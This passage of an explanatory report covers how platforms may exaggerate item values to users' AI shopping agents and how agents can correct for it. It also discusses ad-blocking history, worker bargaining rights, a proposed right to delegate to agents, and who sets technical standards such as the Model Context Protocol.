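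In the paper's mathematical model, each platform offers the user one item per request. The item has a true value to that user, r, between 0 and 1, which the agent discovers only if the user ends up with the item. The platform chooses a level of exaggeration, λ, also between 0 and 1, and the agent sees

reported value = r + λ(1 − r).

An item worth 0.4 appears to be worth 0.7 if λ is 0.5, and every item appears perfect if λ is 1. The platform faces no penalty for exaggerating.

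If agents accept platforms' claims without checking them, the platforms can all end up claiming the maximum value of 1, since any platform that claimed less while the others claimed 1 would only lose customers. The items then look identical, and the agent in effect picks at random. Suppose a user's original platform offers items worth 0.6 and three new ones offer items worth 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. Random choice gives an average of 0.5, so the user did better before the agent started comparing, even though one of the new platforms is excellent.

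The agent can protect its user by keeping a record. After each choice it checks the claim against the item's true value, then subtracts a correction from that platform's later claims. A platform that always exaggerates by the same amount does no lasting harm, because the correction eventually cancels it out. Zheng and colleagues prove that the user's average gain over staying with the original platform is at least

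G − nΨ/T − δ/(2ν).

Here G is the average gain if the agent could see every item's true value, n is the number of platforms, and T is the number of choices the user makes. Ψ is the loss from learning about one platform, and it is at most 1 if each correction depends only on the agent's latest experience of that platform. δ limits how much a platform's exaggeration can vary, and ν measures how random the agent's choices are.

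If exaggeration stays constant and accurate comparison would be worth 0.1 per choice, a user with ten platforms is guaranteed to break even, on average, within 100 choices, or about two years of weekly shopping. With 20 platforms, the limit would be about four years. The guarantee is cautious, since users in one test were clearly ahead after 128 choices, while the formula guaranteed it only after 1,465.

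Early losses can still be severe. Suppose the original platform always offers items worth 0.5, one other offers items worth 1, and 28 offer worthless ones, but all 30 claim 1. Over the first 15 choices, the user gets an average of at most 0.1. Even if the agent finds the best platform early, it keeps trying new ones because they still look just as good.

Coordination could help agents learn faster. In the model, each agent learns only from its own user's choices, so more users don't speed up anyone's learning. But 30 people with the same tastes could each try a different platform, share the results and find the best one in a single round. They would have to keep fake users out of the shared record, and the record would be less useful to people whose tastes differ.

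Simulations with 128 users and 16 platforms gave mixed results. When platforms learned how much to exaggerate and agents believed them, users were worse off on average than if they had stayed with their original platform. When agents kept records, users were better off by 0.048 over 4,096 choices, though they were worse off after the first 64. About a third of them still lost overall.

A second simulation used data on musical instruments from Amazon. Keeping records again helped, but users did not clearly do better than on their original platform. The best item across all platforms was on average only 0.039 better than the best item on the original platform, and the agents lost more than that through randomness in their choices. Users gained on average when the researchers estimated value from customers' ratings instead of from how well a product's description matched the user's profile.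 Whether users gain therefore depends partly on how one measures value, and neither version involved real shoppers.

A platform can also change which products it carries. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* analyses a market in which a platform that would host products A and C for human shoppers may prefer A and B when an AI agent chooses. Consumers gain from the switch if B is good enough to outweigh any losses from price changes.

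These are predictions about incentives, and it is unclear how much retailers already write for agents. Zheng and colleagues cite experiments in which a product's presentation affected an AI's recommendations, but the effects varied between models and strategies.

### When companies give way

Ad blocking also led to a concession. Gamba and colleagues cite an estimate that Adblock Plus alone had about 100 million users by the late 2010s. In 2011 its maker, Eyeo, had introduced Acceptable Ads, a programme that lets ads through if they meet rules on size, placement, animation and labelling. Larger advertisers pay to take part. Opponents of ad blocking sued in Germany, but the courts upheld both the blocking and the fees.

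Some publishers switched to these less intrusive ads, and they had a commercial reason to. In field experiments at Forbes, refusing to show pages to people with ad blockers reduced readers' engagement, while a softer approach kept more of the audience. Commercial ad blockers still work within the Acceptable Ads rules, but uBlock Origin has never accepted them.

Users created the pressure for this settlement, but Eyeo negotiated it and collects the fees. The rules also cover only how ads look, so they do little for people who use a blocker to avoid tracking.

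A boycott with an explicit demand produced a clearer result in 1902 (Levine, 2026, *Reclaiming Worker Power in the Age of AI*). After the price of kosher meat on New York's Lower East Side jumped from 12 to 18 cents a pound, Fanny Levy and Sarah Edelson organised a protest that grew to some 20,000 people. Within weeks the price had fallen to 14 cents.

Levine, who works for New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, thinks such a boycott would be harder today. A delivery app can show each customer a different price, so neighbours can't tell whether they have the same grievance. Users' agents could help by comparing the prices or pay that different people see. This wouldn't require false data or influence over a model, but a company could stop it by blocking the agents.

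### Rights to bargain and to delegate

Workers may gain more from a legal right to negotiate than from a technical contest with platforms that they are likely to lose. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by December 2, 2026, gives people who work through platforms some say over the algorithms that manage them. According to *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026), the directive limits the use of workers' data, provides for human oversight and reviews of automated decisions, and gives workers rights to information and consultation.

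The directive doesn't cover conventional jobs, although 42% of the small and medium-sized EU companies in an October 2026 survey already used AI or algorithmic management. A planned Quality Jobs Act could fill this gap. As of November 30, Roxana Mînzatu, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, hoped the Commission would adopt it in early December with a chapter on algorithmic management. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a final law.

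Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to require risk assessments, independent human review and the suspension of harmful systems. They also think consultation is too weak, because workers who hear about a system just before it is installed have no real influence on it, so they want collective bargaining to cover a system's design as well as its introduction. In an OECD experiment at three German firms, consulting workers improved job quality while preserving productivity gains. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and consultation is weaker than the bargaining Aloisi and De Stefano propose.

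Drivers who could bargain over the pay formula would have less need to manipulate it by refusing orders. But bargaining requires representatives whom the company must deal with, and music fans and job applicants rarely have any.

A right to use an agent would cover more people. In *The Right to be Represented by an Agent*, Wenger (2026) argues that governments should guarantee this right in every interaction, which would make it illegal for Amazon to block people's agents. Companies already use powerful algorithms to make people spend more money or attention, and Wenger wants individuals to have comparable tools. Wenger thinks competition would not be enough because large platforms benefit from network effects and government services are often monopolies.

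A right this broad could also protect agents that overload a website or expose other people's data. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose a narrower right that would let account holders authorise software to do what they may already do by hand. The software would act under the user's identity and within the user's permissions, and the user could withdraw the authority at any time.

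Zhang and Xu analyse three ways of allocating control, using an economic model of a user, an agent's maker and a platform:

- If the platform decides, it can protect its systems and other users. But it can also shut an agent out after the user and the maker have invested in it, or demand a share of the gains. Expecting this, they invest too little.
- If the user decides, this threat is weaker. But the agent's maker doesn't bear all the harm that its software may do to others, so it invests too little in safety.
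- Under certified delegation, the platform must admit agents that meet set requirements, such as clear authorisation, auditable records and limits on how often they contact the site. It can refuse the rest.

In Zhang and Xu's simulations, certified delegation wasted less of the potential benefit than either alternative. They chose the numbers to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from a real dispute. The best arrangement depends on the setting, and a platform may need more control where an agent could expose other people's private data.

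The freelancers' agents would probably qualify for this kind of protection when they edit their users' own résumés. The marketplace could not reject an edit merely because software made it, but it could still delete the dash before training. The right would therefore protect access to the account without giving users influence over the model. The records needed for certification might also reveal who had joined the campaign.

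### Who writes the technical standards

Someone has to decide what certification requires. Gamba and colleagues warn that such choices often look like technical details but determine what software can do for its users. They compare the histories of ad blockers, recommenders, spam filters and robo-advisors (programs that manage people's investments). Their main finding is that individual users can get a better service while users as a group lose the ability to challenge how it works.

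With spam filters, for example, inboxes improved substantially, but organised opposition to how companies filter email collapsed, and an industry forum with restricted membership took over much of the standard-setting.

Providers have also responded by setting advertising standards. In 2017 the Coalition for Better Ads, which Google had co-founded, published a list of unacceptable ad formats. The coalition had no formal representatives of consumers or of the volunteers who maintain blocking lists. Since 2019 Chrome has automatically filtered ads that break the standards, even for people who never installed a blocker. Those people see fewer annoying ads, but Google, the largest seller of the ads the standards cover, now has most of the say over which ones count as annoying.

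Users kept more influence where they had a formal way to object or an alternative to switch to. The US Securities and Exchange Commission regulates robo-advisors, and its rulemaking procedure lets outsiders challenge its rules. When Chrome changed, ad blockers could move to Firefox.

Gamba and colleagues see a similar risk in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to other software and data. Anthropic released it in late 2024, and major providers adopted it within a year. Anthropic has since donated it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation. Platform companies make up the foundation's governing board, and organisations that represent users have no formal standing.

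The four histories show that standards can close off users' influence, but not how often this happens, especially since the researchers picked cases with different outcomes. Some of the histories also have simpler explanations. For example, people may have stopped organising against spam filters because the filters worked. Gamba and colleagues accept that such explanations fit particular moments but argue that none accounts for the whole comparison. Community control also had faults. About 90% of the resource-blocking rules in the main ad-blocking list went unused in typical browsing, and mistakes could persist for months.

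The Amazon disputes fit the warning only in part. Amazon excluded Muse through its terms of use and a technical block, without any shared standard. Comet didn't need a special connection to the store because it worked through an ordinary browser. Outsiders could also take part through the courts. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which published *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, and the American Civil Liberties Union filed a brief against Amazon's interpretation of the law.

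Standards would matter much more if large sites blocked agents that use browsers and admitted only those that came through an approved connection. Whoever designed the connection could decide whether an agent may skip ads or compare its user's price with someone else's. If the connection left out a function, a group of users could not restore it by recruiting more members. Gamba and colleagues think these decisions can still be challenged because the specifications are new and companies have not yet built them firmly into their products.
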